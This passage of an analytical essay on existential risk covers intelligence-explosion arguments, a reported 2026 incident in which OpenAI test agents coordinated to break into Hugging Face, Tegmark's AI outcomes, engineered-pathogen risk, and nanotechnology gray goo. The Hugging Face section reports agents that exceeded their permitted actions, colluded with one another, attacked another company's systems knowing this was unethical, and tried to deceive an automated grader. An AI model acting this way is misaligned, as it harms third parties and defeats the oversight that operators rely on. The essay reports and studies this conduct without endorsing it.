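Several of Thorstad's other objections remain open. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether experiments need computing power in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. There are no good data on which research tasks will resist automation. A thousandfold gain in software efficiency also need not mean a thousandfold gain in intelligence. The estimates of r weaken the claim that diminishing returns must prevent an explosion, but they do not establish that one will happen.

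Anthropic reports that AI did 26% of the company's research and development on its own in August 2026, up from 1% in March, with people supervising only in broad terms. Chan and colleagues think the gains in productivity are probably approaching the level needed to start an explosion, but have not yet reached it. They estimate that if research were fully automated, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ now.

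These figures come partly from companies that benefit if investors and governments believe in rapid progress. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, gives the same warning about predictions from inside the industry. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found the academics more sceptical about explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies. People at the companies may know more about the latest systems, but they also have more reason to be enthusiastic.

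### Would one system get ahead of everyone?

Even very fast progress would not automatically give one machine control of the world. In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence. They expect many systems that depend on one another and on people, as in earlier major transitions in evolution.

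The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object on different grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working. An invention has to be made into a useful product, and organisations then have to learn to use it, often under rules that slow them down. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A brilliant program can't do much without money, legal authority or access to machinery, and they think society should concentrate on limiting access to these. If a system badly misread its instructions, they expect the fault would show up in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones.

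This is the most complete alternative to Bostrom's picture. It probably describes hospitals and government offices well, but it describes AI companies less well, because they adopted AI for their own research within months and their systems can improve the next generation without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt them. Even so, a company would have to turn a lead in research into a lead in the outside world. Chan and colleagues accept that this could take time, because laboratories must run physical experiments and factories need materials.

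They still worry about power, but mainly about who would hold it. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, or a small group with private access to an advanced system might bypass courts and parliaments. In both cases people would be in charge, at least at first. In Bostrom's terms, the result could still be an existential catastrophe if their rule became permanent.

### What happened at Hugging Face

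In July 2026, OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three investigators to OpenAI. Their report, published in August, is the most detailed evidence so far of how current systems behave when a task goes wrong.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a test of hacking skill. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a language model that use software tools and work for long periods without supervision. Each agent was supposed to work alone and attack a practice target in one permitted way. The permitted attack was impossible on an estimated 30 to 40% of the targets.

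About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, with some taking charge and giving out assignments. Many were trying to pass a task they could not solve honestly, and they thought data at Hugging Face might show how the test would be marked. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They expected the marker to check how they had reached each answer, but OpenAI's did not, so they could have passed without the attack.

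The incident supports part of the instrumental convergence thesis. OpenAI had given the agents a narrow goal, and they sought information and access to other people's computers to achieve it. Self-preservation was much less evident. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin or end their own runs, because the results would help the others, and one wrote in its reasoning that the sacrifice was "rational". Bostrom claims only that staying in operation is usually useful, so this does not contradict him, but it is a reason not to assume that these systems have anything like an animal's fear of death.

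The attack also bears on Pinker's doubt that a clever machine would blunder by misunderstanding what people want. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their instructions. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack still joined in, so knowing what people wanted was evidently not enough to make most of them do it. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes one agent that refused on the grounds that the activity was malicious.

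The agents did not come close to gaining a decisive advantage. Most stopped running early on 12 July, apparently because of some outside process, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. They were many copies of two models rather than a single superintelligence, and they sometimes interfered with one another.

The evidence on the treacherous turn is mixed. Many agents wanted to hide what they had done, but in the cases the investigators examined, they aimed to fool an automated grader, not people. They showed little interest in hiding their written reasoning, and there is no sign that they were behaving well while waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. This looks like cheating to pass a test, whereas Bostrom's premise requires an AI to have a long-term plan.

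A treacherous turn would be hard to detect in advance, because good behaviour does little to distinguish a trustworthy system from a patient, hostile one. Sceptics can fairly complain that this makes the premise almost impossible to refute. But if the ability to deceive develops gradually, weaker systems should first make clumsy attempts that people can look for. An investigator's personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last one.

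The three investigators had only six days at OpenAI, which set the period under study and could remove non-public information from the report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the records, and they say they could not rule out that it misled them. Their remit excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour. A researcher told them that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain some of the behaviour.

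Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably read the episode as a failure of computer security and test design, both of which engineers know how to improve. It is harder to reconcile with their expectation that faults will show up in minor jobs first, because OpenAI had not put these agents to work for anyone and they still reached another company's computers. Chan and colleagues take the incident as evidence that systems may act outside the limits their operators set, and fear that more capable ones could persist there and become hard to remove. They add that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, and that flawed systems could pass their faults on to successors they help build.

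The evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes the claims about goals more plausible than they were when Bostrom wrote his book. AI systems sometimes take harmful steps to complete an ordinary task, and they can do so knowingly. Nobody has tested whether a system far more capable than people would behave the same way, could gain a decisive lead, or would go on to kill everyone.

### Twelve aftermaths and some electronic successors

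Losing control would not necessarily mean extinction. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark describes twelve possible outcomes, including some in which people never build a superintelligence.

| Tegmark's name | What happens |
|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | People and machines live side by side, protected by property rights |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve |
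| Egalitarian utopia | People and machines share wealth and abolish property |
| Gatekeeper | An AI prevents any other superintelligence and otherwise interferes little |
| Protector god | A hidden AI looks after people and lets them feel in control |
| Enslaved god | People confine an AI and use what it invents, for good or ill |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of humanity |
| Descendants | AI replaces humanity gently, and people regard it as their offspring |
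| Zookeeper | AI keeps some people alive, much like animals in a zoo |
| 1984 | A surveillance state permanently bans the research |
| Reversion | Humanity returns to a simpler life without advanced technology |
| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out by other means first |

Tegmark does not choose a favourite, and he notes that people disagree about which of these they would want. Several would be existential catastrophes on Bostrom's definition even though people survive. The zoo is one, and so are the permanent ban and the return to simpler life if they last forever, because humanity would never reach technological maturity. Many readers would prefer a quiet life without advanced technology to being ruled by a kindly machine, which may lead them to question that definition.

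Rees takes the takeover story less seriously than Bostrom or Tegmark does. He worries more that societies will rely on large connected systems that nobody fully understands, and that a fault or an attack could then cut off electricity, food or money across whole countries. He accepts that machines may one day surpass us, but doubts that they would be aggressive, because natural selection favoured aggression along with intelligence in our ancestors and designers need not make intelligent machines aggressive.

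In *On the Future* (2018), Rees nevertheless expects electronic minds to eventually succeed human ones and to last much longer. He thinks the change may start among settlers on Mars, who would have strong reasons to redesign their bodies for a hostile planet. Their descendants might become entirely electronic. Electronic beings would not need air, might prefer to live without gravity, and could make interstellar journeys longer than a human life.

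Bostrom could count this as a success, since he uses "humanity" to cover all intelligent life that originates on Earth. On a person-affecting view, whether it was a success would depend mainly on what happened to the people alive during the change. Rees thinks much also depends on whether the machines would be conscious. If they had no inner experience, he thinks their future would look bleak, however much of the universe they came to understand.

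## How could an engineered pathogen threaten humanity?

In 2001 a group of Australian scientists published an experiment in which they had altered mousepox, a virus that infects mice, to make mice infertile. They wanted to spread it to control pests, but the altered virus was always fatal to unvaccinated mice and killed half of the vaccinated ones. It does not affect people. A year later Bostrom used the experiment as his example of how biologists could create a dangerous organism without meaning to.

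Bostrom also feared deliberate attacks with engineered pathogens, which are disease agents that people have altered or built. He thought progress in genetics might allow "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" to make one that could end humanity. He ranked this fifth among the ways humanity might suddenly die out, just behind a badly programmed superintelligence. The mousepox scientists had quickly published their result in an open journal, and he found it hard to see how open research could keep even dangerous discoveries secret. Medicine would improve too, but he saw no guarantee that defences would always keep pace with weapons. In the long run he hoped medical nanotechnology would end the danger, though it would bring dangers of its own.

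The mousepox result is good evidence that well-meant research can produce a dangerous surprise. It is much weaker evidence that an engineered pathogen could cause human extinction, since killing mice in a laboratory is far easier than killing every member of a species that lives all over the world.

### Terror or error

Rees began writing about these dangers in 2002, and his argument is mainly about who has the power to cause harm. Building a nuclear weapon takes large, conspicuous equipment, whereas biotechnology needs only small equipment with many innocent uses. Hundreds of laboratories already study dangerous pathogens. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an essay he wrote with Pinker, Rees (2021) doubts that any government could enforce rules on such work worldwide, any more than it can enforce drug or tax laws.

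Rees expects disaster to come from either "bioterror" or "bioerror", his word for an accident with the same effect as an attack. In 2011 research groups in the Netherlands and the United States made a dangerous flu virus spread more easily. They argued that this would help the world prepare vaccines before a similar virus evolved naturally. Critics replied that the virus might escape or that terrorists might use it. The US government stopped funding such experiments in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017.

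Rees thinks governments and most terrorist groups will hesitate to release a disease because they cannot control where it spreads. He is more afraid of a "deranged loner" with the right training who believes the world has too many people and does not care who dies. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a recent version of the argument, apparently from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He fears that if enough people have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

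Simple arithmetic shows why the number of people matters so much. Suppose ten million people could cause a biological disaster, and each has a one in ten million chance of trying and succeeding in any given year. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/10⁷)^(10⁷) ≈ 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63%

Almost all of these people are harmless, but a disaster in any given year is still more likely than not. Smaller inputs would make that probability much lower.

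| People able to do it | Yearly risk if each has a 1 in 10 million chance | Yearly risk if each has a 1 in a billion chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 50 | 0.0005% | 0.000005% |

Rees predicted in 2002 that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a catastrophic biological disaster. For Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, two experts roughly estimated how many Americans could misuse the genome of a virus. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND put the number in universities at 6,000 to 10,000 and thought that including private companies might as much as triple the total. Michael Montague, who was stricter about access and know-how, estimated 40 to 70. Neither estimate includes the rest of the world, but both are far below ten million. Causing a global disaster would presumably also take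 more than the ability to misuse a genome.

Nobody has measured the chance that a capable person will try. Pinker argues that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a small fraction of those have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a disease. The record so far supports him. Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. She adds that a disease is a poor weapon for almost any practical purpose because an attacker cannot aim or time it, and that bombs and guns are easier to get and use. These drawbacks explain why people with practical goals hold back, but they are less likely to deter someone who only wants to kill as many people as possible.

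The chances may not be independent either. A new technique could make success more likely for everyone at once, and better vaccines could make it less likely. If so, a long quiet period might be a poor guide to the years after a breakthrough.

Even so, the record is enough to reject the first line of the table as a description of the present. If the chance of a disaster were 63% a year, the chance of five years in a row without one, such as 2021 to 2025, would be below 1%. The danger Rees describes depends on how much, if at all, the number of capable people multiplied by the chance that each one acts will grow.

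### Can a novice learn the skills?

One reason to expect slow growth is that much laboratory skill is hard to write down, so someone who has read every published protocol may still fail in the lab. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that biologists acquire this skill through hands-on training with experienced people, and that it includes muscle memory and a feel for when something looks or smells wrong.

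History gives this argument some support. The Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists in a secret weapons programme. *Exaggerating the risks* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes an expert who concluded that, as far as anyone can tell, they never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had members with advanced training in chemistry and biology, killed people with nerve gas but failed in its attempt at a biological weapon. However, both efforts ended in the 1990s, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

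Artificial intelligence might weaken the barrier further if it could replace an experienced colleague. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on tasks modelled on the production of a virus. The language models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

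Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the central tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. Of those tasks, novices did best at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. Combining the results for all the tasks, Hong and his colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

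The trial is better at ruling out a very large effect than a moderate one. Experts and superforecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language model group to finish the central tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with language models got further through the work, completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than the internet group, and this could matter to someone who had more than eight weeks.

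Some of the findings fit the argument about hands-on skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show how to do something. Over the eight weeks, people who used the models came to think less of them, while those without them became surer that the models would have helped. The success with cells counts against the argument, because specialists had expected that task to depend on skills that students normally learn from a teacher, yet more than half the novices managed it using only the internet.

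The participants also had an easier job than a real attacker in some respects, because they had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain the materials, and practised the steps separately without combining them into a complete project.

Language models help novices much more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything they could from the models. About 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

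Smaller trials show a similar split. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2.5-fold improvement in one controlled trial of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but no evidence of any improvement in a laboratory trial with eight people. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work, and that specialists are likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting. Helping specialists could matter more than helping novices, because specialists have much less left to learn.

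The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved greatly since then. In a newer test, reported in the AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten people planned a biological attack on paper with the company's Beam model and ten with a rival model, Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But everyone had an AI model, so the comparison can't show how much either model helped. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

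### The bet between Rees and Pinker

On Long Bets, a website where people stake money on long-range forecasts, Rees predicted that a single biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties. All of them had to fall within six months, and those six months had to begin by the end of 2020. Pinker bet against him in 2017, with the $400 stake to go to charity. Rees said he fervently hoped to lose.

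Pinker had written two books about the long decline of violence, poverty and disease. Rees did not dispute the trends, but he compared them to financial markets, where one crash can wipe out years of steady gains. Pinker accepted that pandemics and wars are occasionally enormous. He replied that prophets of doom have a poor record, that people treat pessimists as responsible and optimists as naive, and that any specific, extreme event that has never happened before is unlikely.

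Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so Pinker had won if the virus passed naturally from animals to people, and Rees had won if it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan.

When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin. Rees and Pinker agreed at once that they could not dismiss a leak of an altered virus from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and they postponed the decision. By June the leak theory had gained support, though most experts still thought an animal origin more likely. Rees and Pinker warned that the question might never be answered, partly because the Chinese authorities were deliberately withholding information.

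In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed to settle their bet by a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which asked whether two such agencies would say that Covid-19 had more likely than not originated in a laboratory. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men who favours the leak theory, only 11 named agencies counted. He went through the list in December 2024 and expected none of them to commit itself. By then forecasters on the site put the chance at 1%. The question closed as "No", and Pinker won.

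The rule depended on what public health agencies said publicly and had little to do with what happened in Wuhan. An agency that thought a leak likely but kept quiet would have helped Pinker as much as one that was sure the virus came from an animal. The FBI favoured a laboratory origin, but its view did not count because it is not a public health agency.

Ridley asked both men what they now believed. Rees thought the odds had shifted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker, who had won the bet, was still uncertain but put the chance of a leak at 60%, so he thought he had probably been wrong about the event itself. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) explained that a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline, whereas a scientist should go on weighing all the evidence. He agreed with Ridley that his victory "does not resolve the scientific question".

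Even a clear verdict on the bet would have been weak evidence about the size of the risk. If the true risk had been as high as 10% a year, Pinker would still have won a four-year bet about two times in three. Proof of a leak would have supported only part of Rees's argument, because it would have shown that professional scientists at a state institute could cause a disaster by mistake, not that a loner with a grudge against humanity could cause one on purpose.

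### From a pandemic to extinction

Covid-19 killed millions of people without coming close to ending civilisation. The Black Death was far worse, killing more than a quarter of Europe's population, but European society recovered. In Bostrom's terms, both were endurable disasters. Even if someone may soon cause a terrible pandemic, it does not follow that the pandemic could kill everyone.

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) give several reasons why disease is unlikely to cause human extinction. The disease would have to reach remote populations, infect even people with rare genetic resistance, and defeat every attempt at detection and treatment. Natural pathogens that kill quickly also tend to have less time to spread.

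They do not think these reasons rule it out. Disease has driven some amphibians and a Christmas Island rat species to extinction. After European diseases reached North America, one indigenous people lost an estimated 98% of its population. No known pathogen combines the worst features of all the others. Evolution probably wouldn't produce one that does, but engineers might be able to.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk in three ways. They took the first figure, 2% by 2100, from the survey at the 2008 Oxford conference. For the second, they began with a report that the US government had commissioned on experiments with potential pandemic pathogens. It put the yearly chance that an accident in American research would start a pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that three-quarters of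 the research takes place elsewhere. That gives a yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8%. Finally, they assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe:

0.016% × 1/10,000 = 1.6 in 100 million

0.8% × 1/10,000 = 80 in 100 million

They concede that the figure of one in 10,000 is somewhat arbitrary.

The third method uses the pattern of past attacks. Small attacks are common and large ones rare, and in the data the number of attacks falls by a factor of about three each time the number of casualties rises tenfold. If that pattern continued all the way up, the share of attacks with more than five billion deaths would be

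(5 × 10⁹)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

If there is one attack a year, and such a huge loss of life has a one in ten chance of eventually leading to extinction, the risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million a year. A similar calculation based on the sizes of past wars gives 0.5 in a million.

The projection extends the pattern about a millionfold beyond the data, because the worst attack Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention in this calculation caused a few thousand casualties. The data also include attacks with chemical weapons, which do not spread from person to person. The death toll from a disease might have a natural limit far below five billion, or it might pass the limit on chemical attacks because the disease spreads. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that all their figures could be wrong by many powers of ten.

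The table compares these results with other estimates, including those from the 2022 forecasters reported in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Source | Period | Chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, for any existential catastrophe | A hundred years | About 3.3% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | By 2100 | 2% |
| Specialists in biological risk, 2022 | By 2100 | 1% |
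| Superforecasters, 2022 | By 2100 | 0.01% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, from past attacks | A century | 0.014% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, from past wars | A century | 0.005% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, from research | A century | 0.00016% to 0.008% |

The highest figure is about 20,000 times the lowest. Most of the disagreement is about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The specialists gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters gave 0.8%, a difference of less than a factor of four. Their estimates for extinction differed by a factor of 100. The specialists' medians imply that roughly one such catastrophe in three would kill everyone, while the superforecasters' medians imply roughly one in 80.

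Millett and Snyder-Beattie blur the same step when they present Rees's even odds for present civilisation as a 50% chance of extinction.

### Is prevention still a bargain?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie argued that even their lowest estimates justify spending on prevention. They imagined a programme that would bring the world's health systems up to minimum international standards for a century at a cost of $250 billion. They assumed that it would cut the risk of extinction by 1%, and that humanity would otherwise live for well over a million years, with about 10¹⁶ years of life at stake. The cost of saving one year of life is then

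cost / (expected extinctions in a century × years of life lost × reduction in risk)

For the survey's figure of 2%, this is

$250 billion / (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) ≈ $0.13

At that price, almost nothing else that governments buy would be such good value.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects here, as he does to Bostrom's totals, that people who escape a pandemic could still die out from another cause. He also doubts that spending today could keep reducing the risk thousands of centuries from now. The table shows the effect of each correction if the total risk is 20% a century.

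| Estimate of the risk | Original cost per year of life | With other risks included | If only this century's risk falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 2% | $0.13 | $50 | $250 |
| Past attacks and wars | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| Research | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. None of the corrected figures in the last column is lower than that. If the total risk is 1% a century, prevention looks better, but its cost falls below $100 only with the survey's estimate.

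However, the calculation includes only the benefit of avoiding extinction. Better health systems would also save lives in ordinary epidemics, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a World Bank estimate that such systems would prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Someone who accepts all of Thorstad's corrections could still support the programme for that reason.

Thorstad also criticises Ord's much higher estimate of one in 30. *Exaggerating the risks* says that Ord's chapter on pandemics presents familiar facts, such as laboratory leaks and the scale of the Soviet programme, but no argument that they justify such a large number. The worst outcome modelled in the American report on risky experiments, which was about a thousand pages long, was 80 million deaths. Thorstad also says that Ord, like Millett and Snyder-Beattie, misdescribes Aum Shinrikyo's aims when he uses the cult as an example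 of a group that wanted to destroy humanity.

He is right that Ord gives no derivation. But a report that did not consider extinction is poor evidence that extinction is impossible. A reader of the essay also objected that Ord's estimate covers the rest of this century, and that home laboratories in 2085 may be able to do things they cannot do now. Nobody could have direct evidence of that today. The objection is fair, but it would apply equally well to almost any forecast of disaster, and it doesn't support an estimate of one in 30 over one in 3,000.

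### Mirror bacteria

Scientists have since identified a danger that neither Bostrom nor Rees described in 2002. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The natural enemies of bacteria might leave it alone too. If it could live outdoors, it might infect people, animals and plants, and spread with little to stop it. The scientists thought making one was probably at least a decade away. Some of them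 had been working towards that goal themselves but gave it up.

The warning is narrower than its publicity suggests. The forum post *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* points out that the warning concerns one kind of bacterium, and that mirror viruses are very unlikely to be a threat because they could not reproduce in ordinary cells. Even for bacteria, the scientists had to rely on indirect evidence, because a direct test would require building the organism they feared.

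Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research should stop. Many mirror-image molecules are harmless and might make long-lasting medicines, and chemists can produce them without living mirror bacteria. A ban on the bacteria would therefore hinder medicine little at present. It should also be easier to enforce than policing the millions of people in Rees's forecast, because for now only a few advanced laboratories could attempt the work.

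## What became of the fear of nanotechnology?

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. Some of these machines could also copy themselves, and they might one day spread freely outdoors. By 2002, molecular nanotechnology was at the top of Bostrom's list of ways humanity might suddenly die out. Twenty years later, books and surveys on existential risk contained little about it.

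### The assembler and gray goo

The basic machine in Drexler's book is the assembler. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote his description of a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a tape and moves the arm. Conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm places them one by one so that they bond to the unfinished product. With the right tape, the product could be another assembler with its own tape and tape reader.

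Drexler also estimated how fast such machines could multiply. He thought one with several arms and a simple computer would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and he allowed a billion to be safe. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, roughly as fast as a bacterium in good conditions. A single machine would make only 36 copies in ten hours. But the copies would make copies too, so the population would double every 1,000 seconds, and after ten hours it would be

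2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

In less than a day, the machines would weigh a ton.

The machines in this example were in a bottle of chemicals and would stop when their supplies ran out. Drexler worried about machines that could feed on living things. They might be tougher than real bacteria, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He thought a simple laboratory accident could start this. The scenario became known as gray goo, though the machines need not be gray or gooey. The name was meant to suggest that machines could defeat all other life and still be less interesting than a weed.

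### Why Bostrom put nanotechnology first

Bostrom took the danger of nanotechnology seriously in 2002, but he separated deliberate misuse from accidents. He ranked deliberate misuse first, ahead of nuclear war, AI and engineered pathogens, and accidental gray goo sixth. He meant the ranking as a starting point for discussion and did not claim much confidence in it.

He gave three reasons for fearing misuse. A destructive machine seemed much easier to design than a defence against it, which would have to work like an immune system for the whole planet. So there would probably be a period when anyone with the technology could do terrible harm. The technology would also be hard to control, because tiny self-copying robots, unlike nuclear weapons, would not require rare isotopes or large, recognisable factories.

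The third reason was war between states. Each side in a nanotechnology arms race would have a strong incentive to keep building weapons, and in a crisis each would gain by striking first. Bostrom cited an argument that both problems would be worse than with nuclear weapons. He considered whether the danger could justify pre-emptive force against a country close to acquiring the technology.

Accidents worried him less because engineers had several ways to prevent them. They could avoid building machines that copy themselves, or they could keep such machines in sealed containers, make them depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, or design them so that almost any copying error would stop them working. He doubted that armies would always take such care. Governments could have used nuclear technology only for power stations, but they built thousands of warheads and kept many of them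 ready to launch.

Rees was more sceptical about the timing. According to Burall's *Will grey goo take over the world?*, Rees wrote in *Our Final Century* that grey goo would break no known law of physics but was as far beyond the technology of the time as a starship travelling at 90% of the speed of light. In an article for the book's launch, Rees warned instead of new "bio" or "cyber" threats.

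### Could an assembler work at all?

The best-known critic of the assembler was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. He argued in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001) that self-copying nanoscale mechanical robots were impossible. He also campaigned for a national research programme in nanotechnology, but he used the word to mean something quite different from building assemblers.

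Smalley made two objections. He thought a machine would have to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction, and because its "fingers" would be made of atoms too, there would not be room for enough of them. The fingers would also be sticky. An atom would tend to bond to the finger carrying it, so the machine could not release it in the right place.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between the two men. Drexler replied that his machines would not have the fingers Smalley described. They would bring whole molecules together in the right position, and the atoms inside each molecule would stay attached to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines that carry out much of the chemistry in living cells, also work without fingers.

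Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he pointed out that enzymes work in water. Living things cannot make steel, aluminium or a crystal of silicon. A robot that relied on enzymes would have the same limits, and one without them would need a kind of chemistry nobody had discovered.

Drexler answered that he had never proposed to put enzymes in the machine. He said it would work more like an ordinary factory, with conveyors and computers, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by controlling where molecules met. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually not the desired one. He thought the reactions that would work reliably in such a machine would probably make "a very, very short list".

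Smalley's argument that controlled synthesis needs water was weak. As Drexler noted, chemists already make diamond and semiconductors by depositing material from a vapour. In a letter in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he wrote that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion, but of none who would defend this claim about water. Smalley's doubt about the list of reliable reactions is harder to answer. Drexler had supported his case with a long book of calculations, but only experiments could show how many reactions would work, and how often.

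Even if Smalley had been entirely right, some dangers of this kind would have remained. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that his two objections apply to building things by positioning molecules, not to self-copying itself. Bacteria, for example, copy themselves with water and enzymes.

Both men also had something at stake. Smalley thought frightening stories would undermine public support for nanotechnology. Drexler wanted the United States to make a large, coordinated effort to develop molecular manufacturing, and told Smalley that failing to do so would amount to "unilateral disarmament". The New Atlantis (2004) held that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's ideas. That may have been true, but building a working machine would require much more.

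### How fast could gray goo spread?

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, examined how quickly such machines could consume all life on Earth if somebody could build them. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000), he estimated that the simplest plausible machine would contain about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. At that speed, if nothing got in the way, one machine could become a mass containing all the carbon in living things after about 109 doublings, or about three hours.

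Several obstacles would slow these machines, however. Machines that drifted on the wind from a single place would need weeks to reach the other side of the world, although an attacker could release them in many places at once. They would also run short of some elements. Freitas calculated that a shortage of sulphur could make the designs of the time copy themselves up to 41 times more slowly.

The most important limit was heat. On Drexler's estimate, making one kilogram of machines would release about 100 million joules. In the last doubling, the machines would consume the remaining half of the world's living matter, about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, and release 2.5 × 10²³ joules. A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, but warming of 4°C would get rid of only about 10¹⁶ extra joules a second. To stay within that limit, the last doubling would have to take

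2.5 × 10²³ / 10¹⁶ = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about ten months. The doublings before it would together take about as long again, since each could be twice as fast as the next.

| Limit on the spread | Time to consume the biosphere |
|---|---|
| Copying speed alone | About 3 hours |
| Wind, from one point of release | About 23 days |
| Heat, with warming of about 4°C | About 20 months |

Freitas chose 4°C because he thought climate scientists would immediately notice warming of that size. Faster machines would produce more heat and so be easier to detect. He concluded that people would have time to respond in every case he examined.

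Some of his own figures are less reassuring than that conclusion. He also considered machines that float in the air, take carbon from it and run on sunlight. They could block out the Sun in two days, and an instrument measuring sunlight would give only three and a half hours' warning before the sky went dark. Freitas suggested that better dust monitors could detect them much earlier. The heat limit would also be far weaker if the machines wasted less energy. Drexler thought that in theory they might need only a thousandth as much energy, though Freitas knew of no design that could do this.

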